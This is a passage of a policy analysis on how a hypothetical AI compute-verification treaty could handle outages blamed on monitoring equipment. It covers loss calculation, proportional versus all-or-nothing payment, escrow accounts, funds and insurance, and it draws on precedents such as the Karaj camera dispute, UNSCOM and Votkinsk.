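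A verdict of "undetermined" can leave out useful information. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 40% chance that the tap was defective, 35% that a router failed, 15% that the host staged the outage and 10% that an outsider attacked. A defective tap is the most likely explanation but still probably wrong. The panel should say which explanations it ruled out and what missing evidence would have changed its mind, so that engineers can start collecting it.

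### Default rules for an undetermined outage

Unless the treaty provides otherwise, the host should bear the loss when the cause remains undetermined, because it had the burden of proof. Under the illustrative clause, the verifier would repay nothing. It would owe a partial payment only if the treaty provided for one. The ICJ's award of a "global sum" to Congo is a poor precedent for partial payment when the cause is unknown. Fietta's *ICJ Awards Democratic Republic of the Congo US$ 325 million* explains that the court was certain that Uganda had caused injury and uncertain only about its extent.

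This default gives the verifier a reason to lose evidence, because it saves millions of dollars if its gateway log disappears and the verdict is undetermined. The treaty should therefore let the panel presume that the equipment caused the outage if the verifier destroyed or withheld evidence that it had agreed to keep and that could have settled the question. The verifier could still rebut the presumption, for example with the recorder's copy of the log. In most cases, a host that loses its own records needs no special penalty, because it will struggle to prove its claim without them.

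An undetermined verdict should also have no wider legal effect. Neither government should be able to cite it as proof of sabotage or cheating, and the host should not gain the right to remove the equipment on that basis alone. The verifier should still replace the suspect device with one from a different production batch, because a 40% chance of a defect is too high to ignore.

The case should stay open for perhaps two years. If the same model of gateway fails in the same way in another country, the panel could combine the evidence and reconsider. The verifier would have to keep the old device and its records for the whole period.

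Finally, the treaty's members should count the outages whose cause remains undetermined, because repeated sabotage is harder to pass off as accidental than a single incident. Suppose a certain type of gateway has typically been involved in about one such outage a year across all monitored data centers. Five or more would occur by chance in only about 0.4% of years, so five in a year should trigger a joint review of the gateway. If all five happened in one country while identical gateways worked normally elsewhere, the reviewers should also examine how that country's data centers operate the gateways and whether someone targeted that country.

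## Calculating and paying compensation

After a panel finds that a network tap caused an outage, the two sides can still disagree about how much the operator lost, and the verifier's government can still refuse to pay. Both problems are easier to handle if the treaty sets the prices used to calculate losses and requires money to be set aside before an outage occurs.

### What an operator can claim for

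An outage can cost an operator money in six main ways:

| Loss | Best evidence | How a claim could be inflated |
|---|---|---|
| Idle computing time | Power readings and job records | Counting chips that were already broken or unused |
| Work lost since the last saved copy of a model | Time stamps on the saved copies | Saying that the latest copy was unusable |
| Restart time | Network and job logs | Including maintenance the operator had postponed |
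| Damaged hardware | The parts themselves and repair bills | Replacing old parts with better ones |
| Penalties owed to customers | Contracts and credit notes | Agreeing to unusually high penalties |
| Delay to a model's release | Internal plans and sales forecasts | Blaming the outage for a delay with other causes |

Lost computing time is the easiest loss to prove, because the machines record when they stopped and restarted. The treaty's power sensors would also show the outage, since a chip in use draws far more power than an idle one.

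Operators can overcharge for damaged hardware even though it is easy to inspect. After UN peacekeepers in the former Yugoslavia moved out of rented buildings, landlords claimed the cost of total refurbishment. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1996) says the landlords did not separate damage by peacekeepers from war damage, poor maintenance and ordinary wear. The UN suspended some of these claims and asked the owners to list only the damage its forces had done. An operator with a burned-out five-year-old switch might similarly ask for the newest model. A treaty should cover a repair or a replacement of similar age and quality.

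Penalties owed to customers are well documented, but the operator helps decide how large they are. If the verifier will pay, an operator has little reason to refuse a customer who wants $1 million for every hour of downtime that monitoring equipment causes. Customers could then indirectly recover the lost income that the illustrative clause excludes. To prevent this, the treaty could cover only the penalties in the operator's standard contract, at the rate that applies to any other outage.

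The international funds that compensate victims of oil tanker spills have a useful general test. Under IOPC Funds' *Claims Manual* (2019), a claimant must have suffered a measurable loss with a reasonably close link to the spill, and must prove the amount. The claimant also signs a declaration listing any other money received, which for a data center would include insurance payments. The funds sometimes compensate fishermen who cannot fish because the water is polluted, even if their nets are clean. Idle time on undamaged chips is a similar loss, so a treaty that covered it would have a precedent.

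### The cost of a six-hour outage

Suppose a tap stops a training run on 100,000 AI chips for six hours. The operator then needs two hours to restart the job and one hour to redo the work done since the last saved copy. It has lost nine hours on each chip, or 900,000 chip-hours.

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) lists a median posted price of $5.45 an hour for renting the newest chips in November 2026. At that price, the idle time costs $3.27 million, the restart $1.09 million and the lost work $545,000, or about $4.9 million in total. Chips from 2020 to 2023 rented for a median of $1.60 an hour, which would make the total $1.44 million.

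The operator also saves some electricity during the outage. If each chip and its share of the cooling draws 1.5 kilowatts, and power costs $80 per megawatt-hour, idling 100,000 chips for six hours saves at most $72,000, which is too little to justify much argument.

The hour of lost work is questionable, because a sensible operator of a cluster this size would save copies much more often than once an hour. Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure about every 18 minutes, and at that rate the cluster would run for a full hour without a failure less than 4% of the time. The treaty could set a maximum interval between copies and exclude compensation for work lost beyond it.

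If the same chips had been serving customers, there would be no training work to redo, but the operator would lose about $13 million in income during the eight hours of downtime and restarting, by Cankaya's revenue estimate. That is three times the rental value of the chips. Operators therefore have a reason to say their chips were serving customers, and the panel should check the job records.

The amount of compensation depends almost as much on the date used for the rental price as on the kind of chip. Rental prices for Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later, according to the investor Tunguz. The nine lost hours would have cost $2.1 million at the start of that period and $4.5 million at the end. A large outage could also push prices up, as operators rush to rent replacements.

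When the UN occupies private buildings without the owner's consent, it can base compensation on local rents before the peacekeepers arrived, because their arrival drives rents up. A facility agreement could similarly use the average rental price over the three months before the outage.

### Paying in proportion to the probability

The panel may not be certain that the tap caused this $4.9 million loss. In the earlier example, the probability was 28% after the service visit and 79% after investigators found the log. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the operator recovers its full loss if the probability is above 50% and nothing otherwise. A proportional rule multiplies the loss by the probability:

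| Probability that the tap was the cause | All-or-nothing payment | Proportional payment |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | $0 | $1.4 million |
| 79% | $4.9 million | $3.9 million |

Over many outages, the proportional rule makes the verifier pay roughly the right total. Suppose there were 100 such outages, each with a 28% probability that the equipment caused it. The equipment would have caused about 28 of them, with losses of $137 million, but the verifier would pay nothing under the all-or-nothing rule. If the probability were 79% for each outage, the verifier would pay for all 100 under that rule, about $103 million too much.

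In a single case, though, the proportional rule always produces the wrong amount, because the tap either caused the outage or didn't. If the chance that the tap was responsible is 79%, the average error is $1.6 million, compared with $1.0 million under the all-or-nothing rule. The proportional rule also rewards weak claims. A host that could show only a 5% chance that the tap was responsible would still collect $245,000, and might file a claim after every breakdown.

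The all-or-nothing rule seems better for ordinary claims. Its main weakness is that a verifier whose equipment probably caused some of a long series of outages could pay nothing, because no host can prove that the equipment caused a particular outage. If the same model of gateway keeps failing in several countries and the causes of the outages remain undetermined, the treaty could let a panel estimate the gateway's share of the losses and divide that amount among the operators.

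### Claims for a delayed model

A claim for a model's late release could be far larger than the value of the lost computing time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter in early 2026. Suppose another company expects a new model to add $16 billion a year to its revenue. Even a nine-hour delay would cost it $16 million in sales, more than three times the value of the lost computing time. If the company said that the outage had made it miss a launch date and delayed the release by two weeks, it could claim $614 million, or 125 times the value of the lost computing time.

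A panel would struggle to separate the effect of the outage from other causes of delay, such as disappointing test results. The operator also chooses the model's release date, and many customers who can't buy the model this week will buy it in two weeks. To prove its case, the operator would have to show its sales forecasts and launch plans to the panel, which includes the rival government's appointee.

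Drafters could reasonably exclude these claims. If operators would not accept a treaty without them, drafters could compromise by capping them at the value of the lost computing time, which would limit this operator's recovery to about $9.8 million.

As with the overall cap on liability, neither the exclusion nor this lower cap should apply to sabotage.

### Setting the cap

UN peacekeeping is a well-known example of limits on what an international body pays for damage. UN General Assembly resolution 52/247, *Third-party liability* (1998), normally bars claims made more than six months after the victim suffers or discovers the damage. The resolution's draft, UN General Assembly's *Third-party liability* (1997), caps compensation for injury, illness or death at $50,000 per person, with the actual amount depending on local standards. The draft also excludes losses that, in the Secretary-General's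 sole opinion, are impossible to verify or not directly related to the damage.

The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1997) gives two reasons for limiting payment. Peacekeepers are in the host country with its consent and for its benefit, so the host should bear part of the risk and top up compensation where necessary. Money spent on claims also cannot be used for other peacekeeping. The report proposes no financial limit for gross negligence or willful misconduct. In those cases, the UN would pay the victim and could then recover the money from the person responsible or the country that sent the troops.

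These reasons apply only partly to data centers. A host that signed an AI treaty has consented to the taps, but much of the benefit goes to the rival that receives the information, which is a reason to set a more generous cap. Rivals would also not let the verifier alone decide which losses cannot be verified.

A flat cap would work badly because data centers vary so much in size. The oil treaties tie the cap to the ship's tonnage, and a shipowner's limit ranges from about $6 million to $125 million at 2016 exchange rates, according to IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025). An AI treaty could set the cap at, for example, three days' rental for each affected chip. At November's rental price, the cap would be $39 million for 100,000 of the newest chips and about $12,600 for a small operator with 32.

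### Direct payment between governments

The simplest arrangement is for the verifier's government to pay after it loses a claim. No one has to set money aside in advance, but payment depends on goodwill that may not last after an accusation of sabotage.

In 2016, the United States paid Iran $400 million in partial settlement of an old claim. According to Mondaq, sanctions led the Americans to deliver the money in cash. The payment coincided almost exactly with Iran's release of five American prisoners, and Republicans called it ransom. A government that paid a rival for a data center outage should expect similar criticism at home.

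Governments can sometimes avoid sending cash by canceling one debt against another. After the UN's operation in the Congo in the 1960s, Belgians filed about 1,400 claims for injuries and damage. The UN later reported that it had accepted 581 of them, agreed to pay Belgium $1.5 million in total, and deducted this from the roughly $3.2 million in contributions that Belgium owed. This approach works only if the host owes the verifier money, and the host must still pay its own operator in cash.

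### The Iran–United States security account

An escrow account is more reliable because a neutral party already holds the money. The best precedent between hostile states is the security account of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal. The two countries created the tribunal in the 1981 agreement that ended the Iran hostage crisis. Its job was to decide claims between the two countries and claims by their citizens.

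The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) describes an account set up for claims against Iran. When the United States released the billions of dollars in Iranian assets it had frozen, $1 billion went into the account, which was held at a Dutch bank with Algeria's central bank as escrow agent. The money could be used only to secure and pay those claims. Iran had to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million, until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award against it.

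The tribunal resolved all of the roughly 4,700 private American claims in its first 20 years and produced more than $2.5 billion in payments, according to a State Department statement quoted by The Jewish Press. In 1990, the two governments agreed on a lump sum for claims under $250,000, and an American program divided it among the successful claimants, who received their full principal and about 35% of the interest. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs* lists 3,066 claims and 1,066 awards for this program.

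Iran's duty to top up the account worked less well. In November 1992, large awards reduced the balance to about $254 million, and Iran did not restore it to the minimum. It argued that the remaining money was enough for the remaining claims. In December 2000 the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal found that Iran had been breaking its obligation for eight years, but declined to order payment because it expected Iran to comply. The United States had also asked to pay any awards it owed Iran into the account until the balance recovered, but the tribunal refused. Iran's duty came up again in a later case before the tribunal.

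An AI treaty should include the remedy that the United States asked for, under which any compensation due to a government would go into the account first if that government's deposit had fallen below the minimum. The minimum could depend on the number of chips that the government monitors, so that it would fall automatically if monitoring shrank. This would avoid disputes in which a government argues, as Iran did, that it is securing claims that no longer exist.

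Funding the account would be harder than in 1981 because there would be no frozen assets to draw on, so each verifier would have to deposit its own money. Giving every verifier the same duty would avoid one of Iran's complaints, that the United States had no matching account for awards in Iran's favor. If an outage at one large data center caused $78 million in losses a day, a $250 million deposit would cover the verifier's three-quarter share for about four days. That is far less than the verifier would owe if a bad update stopped ten such data centers for three days.

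### A fund behind the verifier

The oil treaties deal with very large losses by adding a fund. The shipowner pays first, without proof of fault, and must carry insurance if the ship transports more than 2,000 tons of oil. Victims can claim directly from the insurer. If their losses exceed the owner's limit, the fund raises the total available to about $284 million, and an optional second fund raises it to about $1 billion, at 2016 exchange rates. If this is still too little, every claimant receives the same percentage of their claim.

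The fund also pays when the shipowner is insolvent or has a valid defense, such as that an outsider caused the spill deliberately. Similarly, the shared fund in the illustrative clause pays for attacks through monitoring equipment. By 2025 the IOPC Funds had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid about $1 billion.

The international oil spill fund gets its money from companies that receive more than 150,000 tons of oil by sea in a year. An AI fund could charge a levy on each monitored chip. With 20 million chips, a fund of $100 million would cost $5 per chip, or less than an hour's rental. The verifiers should contribute as well, because operators are the likely victims and would otherwise be paying for one another's losses.

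Another option is to collect money only when it is needed. Under the IAEA's supplementary compensation convention, the country where a nuclear accident happens provides the first layer of compensation, and the other members contribute to a second layer only if the first runs out. Most of each country's share depends on its reactor capacity, and a smaller part on the rate at which it pays UN dues. Collecting money this way keeps it from sitting idle, but would be a poor choice for attacks on data centers because the members asked to contribute might include the state suspected of the attack. That state could refuse on the ground that paying would look like a confession.

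An AI fund should also not copy the oil fund's exclusion for acts of war and hostilities. State-backed attacks through a tap are one of the main reasons to have the fund, and under that exclusion its managers might call such an attack a hostile act and refuse to pay. If the members insist on an exclusion, they should limit it to open armed conflict.

### Why insurance may not pay

Operators and verifiers could also buy private insurance. Insurers would find the risk hard to price because nobody has a failure record for this equipment. Policies for computer outages often have a waiting period of eight to twelve hours, and such a policy would pay nothing for the six-hour outage above.

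Exclusions for war and state-backed attacks are the larger problem. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. It disabled about 40,000 computers at the drug company Merck, which put its losses at $1.4 billion and claimed on its property insurance. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military. Merck's insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike action by a government.

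A New Jersey court ruled for Merck. In May 2023 an appeals court agreed, reasoning that the exclusion applied only when military action was involved and did not extend to a cyberattack on a civilian company. Nearly $700 million was still in dispute then. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack and shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

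An operator might not win a claim like Merck's today, because that case depended on older policy wording. Since March 31, 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required new and renewed stand-alone cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security. The policies must also set out how the insurer and customer will attribute an attack to a state. An attack on one commercial data center would probably not be serious enough to be excluded, but an attack that stopped ten at once, or stopped one that ran hundreds of government systems, might be.

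Insurance rules on attribution could lead the operator to prefer that its government call the outage a malfunction, whatever the evidence showed. Some of the market's model clauses, as revised in January 2023, require the insurer and the policyholder to consider any reasonable evidence, which may include a formal accusation by the government of the country where the affected computers are. In a treaty dispute, that is the host government. If it publicly accuses the verifier of sabotage, the operator's insurer could cite the accusation as a reason not to pay.

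A special policy could avoid this by covering state-backed attacks through monitoring equipment and binding the insurer to the claims panel's finding. Private insurers would probably offer such a policy only if governments agreed to cover the largest losses, as several already do for terrorism. Until then, insurance is best treated as a supplement to the escrow account and the fund.

### Discouraging false claims

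Generous compensation removes an honest host's grievance, but it also makes a false claim more valuable.

Money is a weak motive for staging an outage at a busy data center, because the operator would lose computing time and the host would recover only three quarters of its value from the verifier. The motive is stronger when a false claim requires no additional loss, as when a host blames the tap for an ordinary breakdown or an operator switches off idle chips.

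A fixed tariff for each lost chip-hour makes claims harder to inflate, speeds up payment and lets the operator keep its customer contracts secret. The UN Compensation Commission, which handled losses from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, used fixed amounts for people who had to leave either country, with a limit of $5,000 per family. An AI treaty would need a separate rate for each generation of chip. Otherwise, an operator that lost the use of old chips worth $1.60 an hour could be paid $5.45, a profit of $3.85 per chip for every hour of the outage.

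The tariff should fix the price, but the operator still has to prove how many chips stopped and for how long. When the oil funds' members discussed paying lump sums for small claims with little or no investigation, the idea caused "considerable disquiet," according to IOPC Funds (2012). Members were more supportive of accepting estimates, provided the claimant met a minimum standard of proof and showed a clear link to the spill.

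A deductible, a part of the loss that the operator always bears, would discourage small claims. If it covered the first two hours of each outage, it would reduce the claim in the example by $1.09 million. But the verifier would then pay nothing for a tap that caused a one-hour outage every week. The deductible should therefore apply to the year's total downtime from monitoring equipment, not to each outage separately.

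Audits need to be backed by penalties to deter false claims. Suppose auditors catch one in five false claims of $4.9 million. To make cheating unprofitable on average, an operator that is caught would have to lose the claim and pay a penalty of more than $19.6 million. If auditors caught half, a penalty just over $4.9 million would be enough. Better audits are probably easier to negotiate than enormous fines, and the treaty could take any fine from the host's escrow deposit. The fine should apply only to deliberate fraud, since an operator that fears a penalty for an arithmetic mistake may not report a real outage.

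## When hosts blamed or removed monitoring equipment

Audits and fines can deter an operator that wants money, but a government may have other reasons to blame or remove monitoring equipment. The best evidence of how governments behave comes from five disputes over nuclear, chemical and missile monitoring.

| Case | What the host objected to | Monitoring gap |
|---|---|---|
| Karaj, Iran, 2021 | Saboteurs might have used the cameras | About six months |
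| Iraq, 1998 | Inspectors were spying, and sanctions continued | Almost four years |
| Votkinsk, Soviet Union, 1990 | The rules for using an X-ray scanner | Weeks, for the scanner only |
| North Korea, 2002 and 2009 | American and UN policy | Four and a half years, then more than 17 |
| New START, 2022 and 2023 | Travel restrictions, then the war in Ukraine | Until the treaty expired in 2026 |

### The attack at Karaj

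The closest precedent for a data center dispute began in a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA had cameras there under the 2015 nuclear deal, which gave it more access than Iran's standard safeguards agreement. In February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the deal, Iran stopped allowing this extra access. It let the cameras keep recording but kept the recordings, which the IAEA would receive only if the deal came back into force. The arrangement was due to expire on June 24.

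On June 23, 2021, someone attacked the workshop. Iran blamed Israel and took down the IAEA's four cameras. The agency asked about them in July and August, but its inspectors did not see them until September 4, when Iran had held them for 73 days. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), dated September 7, records that one camera was in pieces, one was severely damaged and two appeared intact. Inspectors recovered and sealed the storage media from three cameras. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing.

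Iran's atomic energy organization said the sabotage had destroyed the records. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called their disappearance "very strange", according to *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022). An attack that wrecks a camera can also wreck its memory, but it would normally leave fragments, and by November Iran had not shown the inspectors any. Because Iran had sole custody of the cameras for so long, nobody outside the country could tell whether the attackers had destroyed the recording or someone had removed it afterwards.

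### The accusation against the cameras

On September 12, Grossi and the head of Iran's atomic energy organization agreed that inspectors could service "identified equipment" and replace its storage media. Later that month, inspectors did this everywhere they needed to except the Karaj workshop. According to Davenport's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* (2021), Iran turned them away there once in September and twice in October.

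Iran explained its refusal in a note of October 28, which the IAEA circulated (*Сообщение Постоянного представительства Исламской Республики Иран при Агентстве*, 2021). Iran argued that the September agreement covered servicing cameras but not replacing damaged ones. It also said it had told Grossi at the September 12 meeting that the agreement left out the four Karaj cameras. The IAEA replied that it had first heard this on September 27. An agreed list of serial numbers would have settled which cameras the agreement covered.

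In the same note, Iran said its security and judicial authorities were investigating whether terrorists had used the cameras to carry out the attack. It asked the IAEA to waive the cameras' immunity so that investigators could use them as evidence. The request cited section 3 of the 1959 immunities agreement, the same provision that would stop a data center operator from suing an inspectorate.

Grossi rejected the accusation. According to the IAEA's *Vérification et contrôle en République islamique d'Iran* (2021), the French text of its November report, he said the cameras were a commercial model that the agency had checked on delivery and kept under its supervision ever since. He agreed that Iranian authorities could inspect them with IAEA inspectors present, but he did not waive the cameras' immunity.

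Gambrell (2021), in *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site*, noted that Iran offered no evidence for its suspicion about the cameras. Spying through them would also have been difficult, because under the 2021 arrangement they stored their pictures on site instead of sending them to Vienna.

Grossi's denial went further than his evidence. He said that nobody could tamper with the cameras, a strong claim for any commercial electronics. Inspectors had not been inside the workshop since February, and Grossi was judging his own agency's equipment before any joint examination. A verifier that denies within hours that its network tap caused an outage would also be claiming more than its evidence supports.

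### The December arrangement

Iran and the IAEA reached a compromise on December 15. That day's edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) lists the terms. On December 19, the IAEA would give Iran's security and judicial officials a sample camera and technical information to analyze, with inspectors present. It would then install new cameras at Karaj before the end of the month.

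Iran's atomic energy spokesman acknowledged that Iran could not open the cameras without the IAEA's agreement, according to IRNA's *AEOI spokesman* (2021). IAEA experts would answer questions from Iranian security officials during the review.

The sample camera served the same purpose as a reference unit kept for an outage investigation. Examining it could reveal a weakness in the design, but not whether someone had altered one of the cameras at Karaj. Inspectors reportedly finished installing the new cameras on schedule, which Iran probably would not have allowed if its experts had found a serious weakness. Business Recorder reported that the arrangement did not deal with the missing recording.

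ISNA's *Iran voluntarily allows IAEA to replace its damaged cameras with new ones* (2021) gives Iran's three reasons for changing its position: it had finished most of its investigation, the IAEA had condemned the sabotage, and Iranian experts would be able to check the cameras. Masterson describes another likely motive, a statement by the United States that it would call a special meeting of the IAEA's Board of Governors if Iran did not settle the matter by the end of the year.

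Iran's fear of sabotage was probably real, but its accusation against the cameras looks mostly opportunistic, though no neutral body ever examined either. Iran had good reason to fear saboteurs, who by its own count had struck its nuclear sites three times in two years. It also asked for a specific remedy and let the new cameras in once it got one. But in September it had let inspectors service 18 cameras, nearly all of them at other sites, which is odd for a government that thinks saboteurs can use such cameras. The workshop it kept closed had reportedly resumed production in August.

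### What the gap cost

The Karaj workshop had no working IAEA cameras for about six months. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that Iran had made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges there since August. On December 1, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had started enriching uranium with 166 advanced centrifuges at Fordow. When a reporter asked Grossi whether the centrifuges came from Karaj, he said that would be "a logical conclusion".

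The IAEA never recovered all the information it had lost. It concluded in *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022) that it could no longer fully establish how many rotor tubes and bellows, two key centrifuge parts, Iran had made since February 2021. It could still have checked whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the surviving recordings.

A six-month monitoring gap at a data center could be worse than one at a nuclear site. Inspectors can look for centrifuges later and count them, but a company that trained a forbidden model during the gap could copy it to a few drives and hide them, and the chips would look the same as before.

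The new cameras operated at Karaj for less than a month. *Iran Moves Centrifuge Parts Production Out Of Disputed Workshop, IAEA Says* (Murphy, 2022) reported that Iran moved the production line to Isfahan in January 2022. Iran notified the IAEA on January 19 and let the agency install cameras at the new site five days later. An operator could move AI work to another building much faster, so restoring the equipment in one building may not restore the verifier's knowledge of the work.

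### Iran's later removals

In June 2022 Iran removed much more equipment without alleging any fault in it. The IAEA's Board was about to censure Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran began disconnecting devices before the vote, and the Arms Control Association describes the removals as retaliation. Iran removed 27 cameras, a device that measured enrichment levels and a flow meter at a heavy water plant. About 40 cameras that the IAEA used under Iran's standard safeguards agreement stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

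This removal was more orderly than the one at Karaj. Iran asked for inspectors to be present, and at the first three locations (a research center in Tehran and two workshops at Isfahan) the inspectors took down the cameras and stored them with their recordings under IAEA seals. This preserved the evidence, but monitoring stopped. The IAEA estimated that it could tolerate an interruption of three to four weeks and would need much stricter checks after a longer one.

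The interruption lasted far longer. Financial Tribune reported that, after a new understanding in March 2023, Iran said about 10 of the 29 cameras and devices it had removed were back at its Natanz enrichment plant. Cameras also returned to the Isfahan workshop that had replaced Karaj.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and by November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors back into them. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared to the IAEA on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning, and 17 months later the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location. It also could not verify 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which it should normally check every month.

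The two sides disagree about who caused this gap. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

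Iran also told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats. It was concerned about confidentiality because the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

These complaints are much stronger than the one about the cameras. The bombing did prevent the June 13 inspection, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. But Iran also benefits from keeping inspectors away from uranium that it has not accounted for. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the refusal comes from fear rather than convenience.

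### Iraq and the hidden antennas

For years, Iraq accused UN weapons inspectors of spying, and the accusation turned out to be partly true. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM placed cameras at Iraqi sites, and relay stations sent the pictures by radio to its Baghdad office.

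In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to gather intelligence. In March, the Washington Post reported that the American technicians who built and maintained the relay stations were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas in the stations that could intercept Iraqi military communications. According to the Post, UNSCOM did not know about the antennas. The commission had started a separate eavesdropping effort to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons from inspectors.

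The evidence came from officials and former inspectors who talked to reporters, and American officials confirmed parts of it anonymously. No tribunal ruled on it. By then monitoring had already stopped. Iraq had ended cooperation with UNSCOM in October 1998, and the inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes. Inspections resumed under a new UN body in November 2002. The UN employed these inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments, largely because of the spying.

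Iraq's suspicion of the monitoring equipment was justified and probably sincere, but its decision to end cooperation was also opportunistic. Iraq wanted the UN to lift sanctions, and until 1995 it had denied having a biological weapons program.

The case also shows why a verifier's honest denial isn't enough. UNSCOM's leaders could have sincerely sworn that the relay stations had no hidden function, and they would have been wrong. Grossi may well have been right about the Karaj cameras, but the UNSCOM case gave Iran a precedent for asking to look inside one.

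Iraq would have been a poor precedent for a compensation claim, however. The antennas collected information and did not break anything.

### The scanner at Votkinsk

The dispute at Votkinsk was over what a scanner could reveal and how the Americans would use it. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the larger SS-25, which left the Votkinsk plant in a sealed canister. Because the two missiles had similar first stages, American monitors at the gate needed a way to check that a canister did not hold an SS-20. The treaty let them use an imaging device that would not damage the missile, and the United States built an X-ray scanner called CargoScan.

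The treaty took effect in June 1988, but the two governments did not agree on detailed procedures until December 1989. In early 1990 the Americans considered the scanner operational. The Soviets said they still had to settle some questions about its use, and they were worried that the images would reveal too much about the SS-25. In March they sent several missiles out of the plant without letting the monitors scan them, and the United States protested.

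The two governments settled the matter through diplomatic talks within weeks, and scanning began. No outside body judged who was right. Other monitoring at the gate continued throughout, and the scanner stayed in use for about a decade.

The Soviet complaint looks mostly sincere. It concerned one device, their worry about design secrets was plausible, and they accepted the scanner once the two sides agreed on how it would operate. They also had little reason to smuggle out SS-20s while destroying hundreds of them under the same treaty. But the Americans could not scan the missiles that had already left. A gateway dispute would carry the same risk, since a verifier cannot later fingerprint traffic that passed while its device was off.

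The dispute might have gone differently if the scanner had damaged a missile after years of operation. In March 1990 both governments wanted the new treaty to work, and neither was asking the other for money.

### Removals that needed no fault

North Korea disabled monitoring equipment without blaming it for any problem. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it had frozen its plutonium program at Yongbyon, and the IAEA monitored the site with cameras, seals and resident inspectors. In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment program, and the fuel oil shipments promised under the agreement soon stopped. In December North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003.

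The IAEA's Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards obligations that February and referred the matter to the UN Security Council, which did not agree on any penalty. The seals had covered about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. Later that year, North Korea said it had reprocessed the rods, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

Inspectors returned in July 2007 after a new agreement. In April 2009 North Korea expelled them again after the Security Council condemned its rocket launch. This time the inspectors removed the seals and switched off the cameras themselves before leaving, and they have not returned. In both cases North Korea used the monitoring as leverage, and no technical investigation would have changed the result.

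Russia's break with New START was more gradual. The two sides had stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia temporarily exempted its facilities from inspection. It argued that Western sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace prevented its inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms. American officials replied that Russian inspectors could still travel to the United States.

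This complaint had some factual basis, because the airspace closures made travel harder. But the treaty's joint commission was the obvious place to solve a problem with flights and visas, and Russia postponed its November 2022 meeting. In January 2023 the US State Department concluded that Russia was violating the treaty, so, as in the other cases, the finding came from a party to the dispute.

Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, citing American support for Ukraine and Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases. These political reasons make the travel complaint look opportunistic. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026, almost six years after the last inspection.

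Satellites helped fill the gap, because they can count missile silos and submarines. They would help much less with AI. A satellite can show that a data center is drawing power and shedding heat, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

### What five cases can support

These five well-known disputes are not a random sample. Hosts have probably raised many small complaints about equipment that technicians resolved and no one wrote about.

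A claims panel should therefore not use these cases to estimate in advance how likely a complaint is to be justified. Of the three complaints about equipment or inspectors, only Iraq's led to good evidence of a hidden function. Even if the three cases were a random sample, one in three would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

The cases also provide almost no guidance on accidental damage, because none of these hosts showed that monitoring equipment had broken part of its facility. A dispute over a gateway that stopped a data center would be a new kind of dispute. The closest event to an outage was the attack at Karaj, which damaged the monitoring equipment too.

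North Korea, Russia and, in June 2022, Iran all stopped monitoring without claiming that any device had failed, which shows that a host with a political reason to end monitoring doesn't need a technical excuse. A generous damage rule would not have kept the equipment in place, because none of them was asking for compensation.

A host's behavior gives some clues to its motives. At Votkinsk, the Soviets objected to one device, left the others running and accepted a practical solution. At Karaj, Iran accepted a technical examination only after it had kept the evidence to itself for 73 days and production had reportedly resumed. After an outage, an investigator could ask whether the host promptly let others examine the suspect device, whether it left identical devices running elsewhere, and what it did in the building while the verifier could not see inside. A careful host could fake good answers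 to the first two questions, but would find it harder to fake the third if the verifier's power sensors were still recording.

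## Keeping monitoring in place during a dispute

The monitoring gap at Karaj lasted six months, but the operator of a large data center could break an AI treaty's main limit during a gap of a few hours. The rules therefore have to restore monitoring much faster than an investigation or a claim can be completed.

### How much computing fits in a gap

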